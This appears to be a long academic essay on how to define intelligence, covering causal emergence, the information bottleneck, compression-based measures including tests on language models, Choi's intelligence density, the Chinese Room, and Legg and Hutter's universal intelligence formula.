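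Erik Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, set out a theory of causal emergence that he had introduced three years earlier with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. Its measure is effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records which state comes next. The effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the state the experimenter chose and the one that followed:

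EI = H(next state) − H(next state | chosen state)

Effective information is zero if the next state is random whatever the experimenter does, or if every choice leads to the same result. For a system with n states, it reaches its maximum of log₂ n bits when each state always leads to one next state that no other state leads to. A light switch that always works has 1 bit of effective information, and a dial with 256 settings that each produce a different brightness has 8 bits.

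A simple example is a system with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with a probability of 1/3 each. From D, it stays in D. If the experimenter puts the system in each state a quarter of the time, the four next states are also equally likely, so the first term is 2 bits. The second term is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, for A, B and C and zero for D, which averages 1.189 bits. The detailed description therefore gives 2 − 1.189 = 0.81 bits.

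If we group A, B and C into one macrostate, the group always leads to itself, and so does D. Setting each of the two macrostates half the time gives 1 bit with no uncertainty left over, which is 0.19 bits more than the detailed description gave. Hoel calls this gain causal emergence. It grows if more states join the random group. With 1,023 states moving at random among themselves and one that stays put, the detailed description gives about 0.01 bits and the grouped one still gives 1.

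Even without noise, having many states lead to the same successor can also lower the detailed score. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six logic gates where this happens. Its effective information is 2.43 bits in full detail and 3 bits after grouping. He compares a good grouping to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct messages over a noisy line but makes sure that each one arrives.

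### The objection to the chosen interventions

The extra 0.19 bits come from the experimenter's choice of interventions, since the data processing inequality, a theorem, rules out any gain from the grouping itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, calls the whole effect a "normalization issue". Setting the four microstates equally often puts the system in the group ABC three-quarters of the time, while setting the two macrostates equally often puts it there half the time. These are different experiments, and Aaronson argues that a fair comparison needs the same one at both levels.

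In the four-state example, his correction removes the gain. If the macrostates get weights of 3/4 and 1/4, both descriptions give 0.81 bits. If instead the microstates A, B and C get weights of 1/6 each and D gets 1/2, both give 1 bit.

Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence*, a post on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that under Aaronson's rule, measuring how strongly a light switch affects a bulb would require counting the microscopic arrangements that make up "up" and "down". Experimenters don't do this. In a trial of two cancer treatments, they give each treatment to half the patients, regardless of how many molecular states it covers.

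This is a good defence of using equal odds at the level where one is working. But it doesn't justify subtracting one result from the other and attributing the difference to the higher level, because the two results measure different things. Hoel conceded that nobody had proved that effective information is the only right measure of causation.

Another difficulty is what it means to set a macrostate. Hoel defines it as the average of setting each of its members, with equal weights. The weights make no difference in the four-state example, where A, B and C behave identically, but he also allows groups whose members behave differently. Total cholesterol, for example, combines two kinds of particle with different effects on heart disease, so raising it has no definite effect unless we specify which kind to raise. An equal-weight average gives an answer, but there is no reason to expect those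 weights to match how cholesterol changes naturally or under treatment.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) accepts that a coarse description can be more informative in Hoel's sense but denies that it adds any causal power. Any intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on some microstate, so both descriptions refer to the same physical process. Interventions become more reliable because we have grouped outcomes that we are "happy to treat as equivalent". We presumably have a reason for treating them as equivalent, which raises the question of purpose.

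### Hoel's revision

Hoel (2025) rebuilt the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, partly in response to the criticism of equal odds. The journal *Patterns* published the new version in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026). The new theory replaces effective information with two quantities. Determinism is how certain the next state is, given the present one. Specificity is the degree to which different states lead to different next states. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the score of a description is their sum minus 1. This score equals effective information divided by log₂ n, its maximum for n states.

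The revision also replaces the search for one best level with a step-by-step calculation. It starts from the most detailed description, moves to coarser ones, and measures what each step adds to the score. For the four-state system, the calculation goes as follows.

| Description | Number of states | Effective information (bits) | Revised score | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 | – |
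| AB, C, D | 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| ABC, D | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Most of the gain comes from the last step, which makes this system "top-heavy" in Hoel's terms. He measures how widely the gains are spread across the levels by their entropy, which he calls emergent complexity. Here it is 0.87 bits, and the maximum for two steps is 1 bit.

The 2025 theory followed a single path from fine to coarse. Jansma and Hoel extended it to every possible grouping, comparing each with all the finer ones that lead to it and keeping only those that add something. In one example, a six-state system scores 0.63 in full detail. A well-chosen grouping raises this to 0.84, while another with the same number of macrostates lowers it to 0.13. In some systems the comparison leaves only one coarse level, while in others the gains are spread over many. The method requires every transition probability of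 the detailed system, and these are rarely known for anything one would call intelligent.

Hoel correctly states that gains now appear even when the same distribution of interventions applies at both levels, and the four-state system shows why. With the matched weights of 3/4 and 1/4, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits. The revised score divides this by 2 for the detailed description and by 1 for the grouped one, giving 0.41 and 0.81. The number of bits is the same, but the score doubles because a larger share of the grouped description's capacity makes a difference to what happens next.

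Hoel can reasonably reply that this is a fact about causes. Being in the group ABC is necessary and sufficient for being in ABC at the next step, while being in A is neither necessary nor sufficient for any particular next state. But he presents the theory as showing that higher levels add something beyond compression, and a score that rises because a description has dropped distinctions that don't affect what happens next looks much like a measure of good compression.

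Ignoring almost everything would also be an easy way to get a high score. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that later versions of the original theory guard against this by requiring macrostates to predict microstates to a prescribed accuracy, but someone still has to choose that accuracy.

According to the review *Emergence* (2025), Klein and colleagues applied the original measure to the protein interaction networks of more than 1,800 species and generally found larger gains from coarse-graining in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. This suggests that the measure reflects some real feature of how those networks are organized, but it doesn't show that the organisms use the higher level.

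### The information bottleneck

Another approach makes no claim that coarse-graining adds information and asks only how much one can discard without losing what matters. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 1999 as the information bottleneck. It involves three variables: an input X, something Y that one wants to know about, and a summary T computed from X alone. The best summary is the one that minimizes

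I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits T keeps about the input X, which should be small. The second is the number of bits T carries about Y, and β sets how many bits of storage we accept for each one. If β is 1 or less, the best policy is to store nothing, because T can't contain more information about Y than about X. As β rises, the best policy keeps finer distinctions, as long as they help predict Y.

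In the four-state system, let X be the present state and Y the next one, with all four states equally likely. X has an entropy of 2 bits and carries 0.81 bits about Y. A summary that records only "ABC" or "D" keeps 0.81 bits about X and still carries all 0.81 bits about Y. This grouping is good because it loses no information about Y, not because it adds any. The bottleneck therefore gives the same grouping as Hoel's theory without any special choice of interventions.

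The bottleneck also ranks the cat-recognizing program above the camera, reversing the order given by plain mutual information. Let X be a picture of a million pixels and Y whether it contains a cat. The bottleneck penalizes the camera for keeping a million bits, which provide at most one bit of information about Y, and penalizes the program for keeping only one.

But the best summary depends on the choice of Y. If Y is whether the picture shows daylight, the best summary leaves out cats and keeps brightness. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one Y to another, so the user has to choose the question before the bottleneck can find the right level for it.

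### Levels that predict themselves

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, propose a criterion that doesn't need an outside question. Their model is software. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b and not on what each electron in the transistors is doing. A level of description is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full details would:

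I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

X is the detailed process and Z is the coarse-grained one. In the four-state system, the level that distinguishes only ABC from D is closed, because knowing which of A, B or C the system is in doesn't help predict whether it will be in ABC later.

A screen that shows red or green each second is not a closed level if, for example, the machine driving it tosses a fair coin one second ahead and stores the result. The colours shown so far carry 0 bits about the next colour, while the machine's full state carries 1 bit, so anyone who wants to predict the screen has to look inside the machine.

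Rosas and colleagues compare two ways of building a minimal predictor for Z. One may look only at the history of Z, and the other may look at the detailed history of X. Each sorts histories into groups that lead to the same forecasts, known as causal states. If the two predictors have equivalent states, then every distinction that makes a difference to Z's future is visible at the level of Z, and Rosas and colleagues call the level causally closed. They prove that this condition is equivalent to informational closure. (The word "causal" is only fully justified if X includes everything relevant. If something is missing from X, the causal states are the best available predictors and may not be causes.)

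When Z is a grouping of present states, closure also implies that the minimal predictor for Z is a coarse-grained version of the one for X. The higher level then carries out a self-contained part of the whole system's computation. The closed levels form a hierarchy, from the full details to a description with a single state. In a system without memory, a level is closed if all the microstates in each group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups.

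Closure doesn't guarantee that a level is interesting. If part of a system is pure noise, unrelated to anything before or after, it can't be predicted from its own past or from the system's full details. Both sides of the equation are therefore zero, and the noise counts as closed. A description that assigns the number 1 to every state is closed too. Rosas and colleagues address this by classifying levels according to the computation each performs. Noise and constants both fall into the trivial class at the top of the hierarchy, and exact copies of a process count as one. This identifies the worthless levels, but usually more than one non-trivial level remains. Hoel objects that closure shows only that a description is valid and doesn't measure what it contributes.

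### Whether levels depend on a purpose

The strongest reason to doubt that the discrimination account can do without goals is that a level of description seems useful only for a particular purpose. With a pack of cards, someone playing snap needs to tell apart only the 13 ranks, someone who has to follow suit needs only the four suits, and someone checking for missing cards needs to tell apart all 52. It seems pointless to ask which description is higher-level without specifying a purpose.

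This objection is only partly right. Whether one grouping is coarser than another is a mathematical fact, and so is whether a level is closed, once the detailed process is given. Suits are coarser than cards whatever anyone wants to do with them. But the measures do seem to support the objection about which groupings a system ought to represent, since the bottleneck needs a target variable Y and Hoel's groups need outcomes that someone regards as equivalent.

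People who agree that a level should be useful can disagree about what it should be useful for. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) argues that the ultimate test of a level is whether it allows control, and that prediction alone is not enough. Prediction and control can favour different levels. A barometer reading helps to predict a storm, but moving the needle does not change the weather. Rosas and colleagues point out that it is very hard to change the momentum of a chosen molecule in a glass of water but easy to warm the whole glass, so temperature is a good level for anyone who has to act on the water.

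A defender of the discrimination account can reply that one choice of Y requires no outside purpose. For any system that receives a stream of inputs, X can be the past inputs and Y the future ones, and the system can keep whatever in X helps to predict Y. With no limit on memory, this selects a definite set of distinctions, the causal states of the input stream. Rosas and colleagues describe these as a kind of information bottleneck, the coarsest grouping of histories that loses no predictive power. This choice of Y also solves the problem of noise and constants, because a memory that records only them carries no information about future inputs.

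In one simple example, a stream of zeros and ones has ones only in runs of even length. After a 0 or a completed pair of ones, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal odds. After an odd number of ones, it must be another 1. To predict this stream as well as possible, a system needs to remember only whether the number of ones since the last 0 is odd or even. That fact carries 0.25 bits about the next symbol, whereas the latest symbol alone carries only 0.04. It is higher-level in both senses, since it depends on how several symbols relate and groups together many different histories. Tracking whether a count was odd or even seemed pointless for a thousand random pixels, but here the structure of the stream makes it useful, regardless of anyone's goals.

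This seems to me a real answer to the objection that levels are arbitrary.

The weather-forecasting program would probably come to represent fronts and storms in this way, because they are what it can learn from past readings that helps it predict future ones.

The reply takes the inputs for granted, although a system with different sensors, or one that predicts a minute ahead instead of a year, would end up with different levels. It also doesn't explain why a system should predict at all, and whether prediction is itself a goal is a separate question. The most serious gap is how to choose which information to keep. Memory is always limited, so a system must give up some predictive information, but every bit counts equally in the mathematics. For a hare watching a field, swaying grass may account for far more of the predictable change in what it sees than a fox at the edge of the wood does.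 If so, a hare that could keep only a few bits would predict its future input better by tracking the grass instead of the fox.

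## Definitions by compression and generalization

A system with little memory can save space by storing a rule instead of the facts that follow from it, which is a form of compression. For example, a short multiplication routine can replace a long table of products. A rule can also generalize, giving right answers in cases that nobody stored. A child who has only memorized the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 can recall 7 × 8 but can't work out 86 × 47, while one who has learned long multiplication can work out both. Most teachers would say that only the second child understands multiplication.

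Definitions of intelligence based on compression and generalization belong on the discrimination side. A rule can be shorter than the list of cases it covers only if the cases are related, so finding such a rule means finding higher-level information. Neither the length of a rule nor the number of cases it covers seems to involve a goal.

### Solomonoff's theory of induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI research, turned the preference for short descriptions into a general method of prediction. The method considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. As *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out, the probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that produce it:

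P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the sum runs over all programs whose output starts with x. The probability that the symbol a comes next is P(xa) / P(x).

Suppose only two programs fit the data. One is 20 bits long and outputs a 0 next, and the other is 30 bits long and outputs a 1 next. Their weights are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, a ratio of 1,024 to 1, so the method gives a 0 a probability of 99.9 per cent.

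The best argument for such a mixture is a theorem that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves in two lines. It measures a predictor's loss at each step as −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 costs 3. If w is the weight that the mixture gave a particular predictor at the start, then on any sequence whatever

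loss of the mixture ≤ loss of that predictor − log₂ w

This holds because the mixture's probability for the sequence is a sum, and one term of the sum is w times the predictor's probability. If the predictor is a 100-bit program with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits more than the program's, even over a trillion symbols. The mixture can therefore learn a pattern that has a short description with little extra loss.

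The theorem doesn't show that the world favours simple patterns, because it holds for any positive weights, including weights that favour some long programs over shorter ones. Sterkenburg criticises the claim that Solomonoff's theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor. He also questions the theory's use as an ideal for machine learning.

A further problem is that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a short program can generate a binary sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next symbol to which it assigns a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least 1 bit on every symbol and never improves, although the short program predicts the sequence perfectly. A computer can approximate the version of Solomonoff's predictor that Leonid Levin later made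 rigorous, but Sterkenburg argues that a generalized form of Putnam's argument still applies to it.

### Compression tests on language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. A technique called arithmetic coding turns those probabilities into a compressed file whose length is almost exactly the model's total loss in bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), compressors built on such models get Wikipedia text down to 0.85 bits per byte, while the common program gzip needs 2.58. Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that good predictors correspond to good compressors that satisfy a condition called monotonicity. The condition is necessary if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. (Modern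 cryptography assumes that there are.)

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the use of text compression as an intelligence test to a 1999 proposal by Matt Mahoney. Since 2006, the Hutter Prize has rewarded people for compressing a file of Wikipedia text. The prize inspired *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), an attempt to approximate the best possible compressor with a neural network. If compression is intelligence, models that compress better should do better on other tests.

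The most recent evidence is unfavourable. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) examined 85 versions of one network, all trained on the same documents in the same order but with different tokenizers, the components that cut text into the units a model reads. They measured how many bits per byte each version needed for the problems and reference answers of four benchmarks, and compared this with its scores. A correlation near −1 would have been strong support, but they found +0.02 for a grammar test, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for mathematical word problems.

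Schaeffer and Koyejo also explain how compression and accuracy can diverge. The code length of an answer includes every bit of it, whereas a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest. They split the code length into the bits needed to give any of the listed options and the bits needed to choose the right one. Their example is a model that has learned nothing and gives every unit of text the same probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this model needs about 135 bits to encode the average correct answer, and only 40 of them are for the choice. With a much larger vocabulary, the code length rises by 27.8 bits, 20 of them unrelated to the choice, and accuracy stays at chance. Like the swaying grass in the hare's field, most of these bits count in full towards the total but hardly matter for the task.

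Comparisons between models of different sizes seem to support the theory much better. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected 7,000 samples of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code, all published recently enough that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The best of the 80 models they tested, Google's Gemma-4-31B, compressed the text to an average of 6 per cent of its original size. Across all 80, the rank correlation between the compressed size of technical text and accuracy on MMLU was −0.884. An earlier study, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), reported a correlation of about −0.95 for 31 models on 12 benchmarks.

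These results are compatible. In the data that Tan and colleagues collected, a simple curve based on the number of parameters accounts for 91.5 per cent of the variation in compression. Larger models also tend to score higher on almost everything, so size could explain much of the agreement. The 85 versions of a single network hardly differ in ability. Their scores vary only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as scores from repeated runs of the same model, which weakens any correlation. Wissler's correlations were weakened in the same way because all his subjects had already been admitted to Columbia. Compression seems to be a good guide to large differences between language models but a poor one to small differences, so it is useful as an indicator of intelligence but not as a definition.

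The tests also leave out half of the original idea, because they count the bits in the compressed text but not those in the model. Gemma-4-31B has 31.3 billion parameters, which take up about 63 gigabytes at 16 bits each, hundreds of times more than all the text in the test. The Hutter Prize avoids this omission by adding the size of the decompressor to that of the compressed file. A short training program could be sent instead of the parameters, because it can rebuild the model while it decodes the training text. The relevant loss would then be the one accumulated during training, which these tests don't measure. *Information Capacity* (2025) accounts for the model differently, by relating how well it compresses to how much computing it needs.

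### Choi's intelligence density

Kang-Sin Choi's definition, published in April 2026, does count the system's own description. Its measure, intelligence density, is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

C is the number of bits needed to describe the whole system, including any stored data, and N is the number of its independent outputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly shortens the shortest description of the other. Paraphrases of one sentence therefore don't count separately. Neither do successive numbers from a pseudo-random generator, because each number determines the next.

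A rock scores zero because Choi credits it with almost no independent outputs. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two input bits differ and 0 if they match, scores 0.25. This figure comes from describing the gate by the four output bits of its truth table and counting two outputs, which gives log₂ 2 / 4. A lookup table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (m × b). Doubling the number of entries adds only 1 to the numerator but doubles the denominator, so the score falls towards zero as the table grows.

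Multiplication behaves the opposite way. Choi estimates that the school method takes about 800 bits to describe, 700 for the table of one-digit products and 100 for the rules about digits and carrying. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so the density is roughly 6.6n / 800.

| System | Input pairs covered | Description (bits) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of one-digit products | 100 | 700 | 0.009 |
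| Table of products up to 99 × 99 | 10,000 | 140,000 | 0.0001 |
| School method, one digit | 100 | 800 | 0.008 |
| School method, two digits | 10,000 | 800 | 0.017 |
| School method, 1,000 digits | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 800 | 8.3 |

(For the larger table Choi allows 7 bits per entry, but products as large as 9,801 need 14.)

Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its density grows without bound as the domain grows, and merely memorizes if its description grows with the number of outputs. Circuits for adding n-bit numbers fall in between, and Choi describes them as computing but not knowing. They need more gates when n is larger, so their description grows in step with the logarithm of the number of outputs, and their density stays about the same.

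The density is a poor way to rank intelligence. Choi puts the human brain at about 10¹⁴ bits, so at multiplication the 800-bit method is over a hundred billion times as dense as a person. He accepts this as a consequence of breadth and lets a system add up the logarithms of its outputs from separate domains, but a brain would need over a hundred billion domains the size of multiplication to match the 800-bit method. The definition is still useful for the yes-or-no question of whether the density grows without bound. The answer doesn't depend on how finely one describes the system, because describing a brain by its synapses instead of its neurons multiplies C by some factor but doesn't stop a growing density from growing.

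It is also unclear what to count. For multiplication Choi counts pairs of inputs, but the figure of 0.25 for the XOR gate seems to count different output values. (With input pairs, the same four-bit description would give 0.5.) The choice hardly matters for multiplication, since the number of different products also grows very fast, but it does matter for a program that tests whether a number is prime. That program handles numbers of any length but has only two outputs, yes and no, so if outputs are counted its density never grows. One could make the density grow by giving the program a list of n numbers and treating the n answers as a single output. But by the same method, an XOR gate given one pair of bits after another would also "know".

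### The Chinese Room and the lookup-table machine

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. The book identifies the characters only by their shapes, but by following it he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program deals only with the form of symbols (syntax), and syntax is not sufficient for meaning (semantics).

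Choi argues that syntax is sufficient for meaning, at least in any domain where one can specify which outputs are correct. He holds that meaning in such a domain consists in selecting the right operations and applying them in the right order. His example is a man who can only add single digits and carry. With a sheet of paper, he can still multiply 34 by 27 by splitting the numbers into digits, adding repeatedly and summing the partial results. If he leaves out the carrying or does the steps in the wrong order, the answer is wrong. If he does every step correctly for any numbers, Choi sees no further question about whether the system knows multiplication.

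On this account, the Chinese Room as a whole knows Chinese if its book contains a limited set of rules that also handle questions the book's author never thought of. This holds whether or not the man inside knows Chinese. If the book instead lists a reply to every possible question, the room has only memorized its answers.

This distinction is useful, and Searle doesn't make it in his story. But Choi's argument succeeds partly by definition, because he defines meaning as the right arrangement of operations, which makes that arrangement sufficient for meaning. He acknowledges this when he calls his account "a competing frame rather than a refutation". He doesn't address conscious experience, and he reserves "understanding" for the ability to construct or change a rule, which he doesn't yet offer a way to measure.

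In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and finds its replies by looking them up. It would talk just like a person, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence, and he concluded that intelligence can't be a matter of behaviour alone. The machine isn't intelligent under Choi's definition either, because the definition takes what is inside it into account through the machine's description length. Choi adds that such a machine fails as soon as someone goes beyond what it has stored, for example by combining two subjects that it covers only separately. Storing all those conversations would also be impossible. Even if only four words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be about 10³⁰¹ conversations of 500 words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

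Block, however, specified conversations of limited length, and density cannot grow without bound in a limited domain. Strictly speaking, nothing can then "know" the domain. We can still compare densities at a fixed size, and for long conversations any compact program would be vastly denser than the table. In a small domain, a table can be denser than a program. For example, the table of one-digit products is slightly denser than the school method of multiplication, because the method's extra rules are useless for one-digit numbers.

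Fewer than 6,000 positions can occur in noughts and crosses, so someone who has mastered the game can't "know" it in Choi's sense unless we enlarge the board. Choi does this for chess by allowing any number of squares. But programmers usually write chess engines for 64 squares, and many would fail on 81. We call these engines good at chess because they play well on the ordinary board, and how they would perform on a larger one seems irrelevant.

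A finite version of the test would work better. If a system gives more right answers than its description has room to store one by one, it must be using some rule. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than any memory could hold, so a machine that multiplies randomly chosen pairs correctly can't be looking up the answers. For practical use, Choi similarly recommends picking a problem too large to memorize and checking whether each step follows from the one before by a short, regular rule. The tester also has to know what tools the machine uses, because a machine with access to a calculator may contain no rule for multiplication. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), which extends compression measures to AI systems with tools, treats the tools as a shared resource for decoding.

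### The copying machine

A program that copies its input is a bigger problem for Choi's definition than Block's machine is. If the input is a string of n bits, the program has 2ⁿ possible outputs, and for random inputs they are independent, since knowing one random string doesn't help to describe another. The program's length doesn't depend on n, so if it is 100 bits long, its density is n/100. This grows without bound as n increases, so by Choi's definition the program "knows". When the input is two long numbers, the copying program is eight times as dense as the 800-bit method that multiplies them.

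Choi's closest reply concerns a source of true randomness, such as a Geiger counter, which he concedes technically meets the criterion. He says that correctness then decides whether its outputs are directed at a domain. Elsewhere he keeps correctness out of the definition, so that a system with endless wrong answers is "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer". Neither remark excludes the copier, because even if outputs must be correct, it copies every string correctly, including strings nobody has seen before. To exclude it, the definition would also have to specify which domains count, and include multiplication but not copying.

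The definition then includes a standard of success, but not yet a goal. Seven times eight is 56 whatever anyone wants, and a calculator can get it right or wrong without having a goal. (Choi's rule for multiplying does check whether "the goal has been reached", but this may only mean that a counter has reached 4.) Choi holds that his measure captures the capacity that makes achieving goals possible, so nobody has to specify the goals. The copier example shows that the measure also captures capacities that help little with most goals.

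Counting only what a machine adds to its input, in order to exclude copying, would favour long programs and so defeat the purpose of the definition. The input and the program together are enough to reproduce the output, so an 800-bit program can never add more than about 800 bits.

A better solution is to test prediction. A copier outputs each symbol only after receiving it, so its output doesn't predict the next symbol and earns no credit under the Solomonoff loss. Predictions can be checked against the next symbol in the data. We still have to choose prediction as the task, but we don't have to choose a separate domain for each machine.

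### Wolfram's doubt

Another response to the copier is that copying is too simple a computation to count as intelligence. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2018), the physicist says that intelligence requires some level of sophisticated computation, and that we wouldn't call a thing intelligent if it could only add two numbers. But he doubts that this requirement, or any other general one, can separate intelligent systems from the rest of nature.

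His evidence comes partly from cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change colour according to one fixed rule about their neighbours. One such rule, Rule 110, takes only eight bits to write down, yet Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting row. The rule would presumably also pass Choi's test, since wider rows produce a growing number of different results while the rule stays the same.

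In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram finds each of the usual signs of intelligence in systems that nobody considers intelligent. A fluid that carves a lasting pattern into a solid surface has a kind of memory, because past flow shaped the pattern and the pattern affects later flow. A fluid moving around a complicated object settles into a pattern that minimizes the energy it dissipates, which he counts as adaptation. He guesses that any workable definition will have to include rather specific details of human intelligence. In the 2018 answer, he compares this with life. All life on Earth shares a "thread of history", with the same RNA and cell membranes, and we don't really know what life would be in the abstract.

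A quantity found throughout nature can still be useful if its value varies, as temperature does. Wolfram's doubt counts heavily against definitions that require only that a system can perform sophisticated computation, since a great many systems can. It counts less against definitions based on predicting something in particular. A storm may involve as much computation as the program that forecasts it, and possibly far more, but on Monday the program can describe much of the state the storm will reach on Thursday, in far fewer bits than it would take to specify the moving air.

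## Definitions by success at goals

Goal-based definitions start from what a system achieves rather than what it can tell apart or predict. William James gave the classic version in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), while looking for an outward sign that something has a mind.

William James held that a thing shows it has a mind when it pursues future ends and chooses the means to reach them. In his example, Romeo goes to Juliet about as directly as iron filings fly to a magnet, until something blocks the way. If someone covers the magnet with a card, the filings press against the card and stay there, although they could reach the magnet by going round the edge. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another way. Romeo's end stays the same and "the path may be modified indefinitely", while the filings always take the same path and reach the magnet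 only if nothing happens to be in the way.

James's criterion could be tested by putting an obstacle in a system's way and seeing whether it reaches the same outcome by another route. A thermostat passes a very easy version of this test, because it runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window. If someone unplugs the heater, it has no other way to warm the room. A thermostat, a frog and Romeo seem to differ in degree, according to how many kinds of obstacle they can get round, although James wanted a yes or no answer about minds. A measure of intelligence would have to add up those successes somehow.

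John McCarthy's best-known definition of intelligence, which *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes, is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical advantages. For example, a bulldozer can go straight through a wall that a person has to climb, but it can do so because of its weight and engine. The definition doesn't explain how to measure the computational part separately.

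### Legg and Hutter's formula

By Legg and Hutter's own definition, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a formula, they use reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward varies between environments.

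In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and it wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. Always guessing one head therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and always guessing two earns 25 cents. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

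The universal intelligence of an agent π is a weighted sum of its results in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter limit to at most 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. As in Solomonoff's theory of induction, each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

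There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they want to reward agents that expect simple patterns. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

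The formula ranks simple learning programs in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random does badly. One that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation does better, and one that also remembers its previous action can learn to alternate between two buttons when alternating is rewarded. Planning ahead also helps. In a game modelled on a playground slide, a shortsighted agent stays at the bottom because climbing earns nothing on the first turn, even though climbing and then sliding down earns about five times as much as resting for both turns.

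Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. If the shortest program for a chess environment took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to its score. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its complexity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because K is not computable.

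An agent doesn't need to have any goals to get a score under this definition, because the formula applies to every rule for choosing actions, including one that ignores the reward. The goals are part of the test, whereas James was looking for ends that the creature itself pursues. How to tell whether a system has such ends is a separate question. The forecasting program would also get some credit under the formula, since some environments reward correct predictions and require no other kind of action. Legg and Hutter think tests made up only of such tasks are too narrow, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

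### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, while agent B's is 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second. On another reference machine, the two lengths could be swapped.

| Program lengths | Weights | Score of A | Score of B |
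|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 bits | 0.125 and 0.031 | 0.116 | 0.091 |
| 5 and 3 bits | 0.031 and 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.128 |

Agent A is more intelligent on the first machine and agent B on the second, although neither agent has changed. The few bits of complexity that a change of machine can add hardly matter for a long string, but they matter here because complexity is an exponent in an environment's weight. A difference of 2 bits changes the weight by a factor of 4, and 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million.

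Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could affect the ranking, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They start from any computable rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, and construct a reference machine that gives half of the total weight to one environment. This environment behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the rule, but once the agent breaks the rule, the reward is zero forever.

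Suppose the usual mixture has one hundredth of the special environment's weight. An AIXI built on this machine then considers the special environment about 99 per cent likely, so it can expect less than 0.01 from disobeying. It therefore obeys as long as it can expect more than that from obeying. It never finds out that the threat is empty, because an agent that obeys observes the same thing whether or not the threat is real. In a task that rewards correct predictions, AIXI can get stuck with a rule that predicts one bit in three correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

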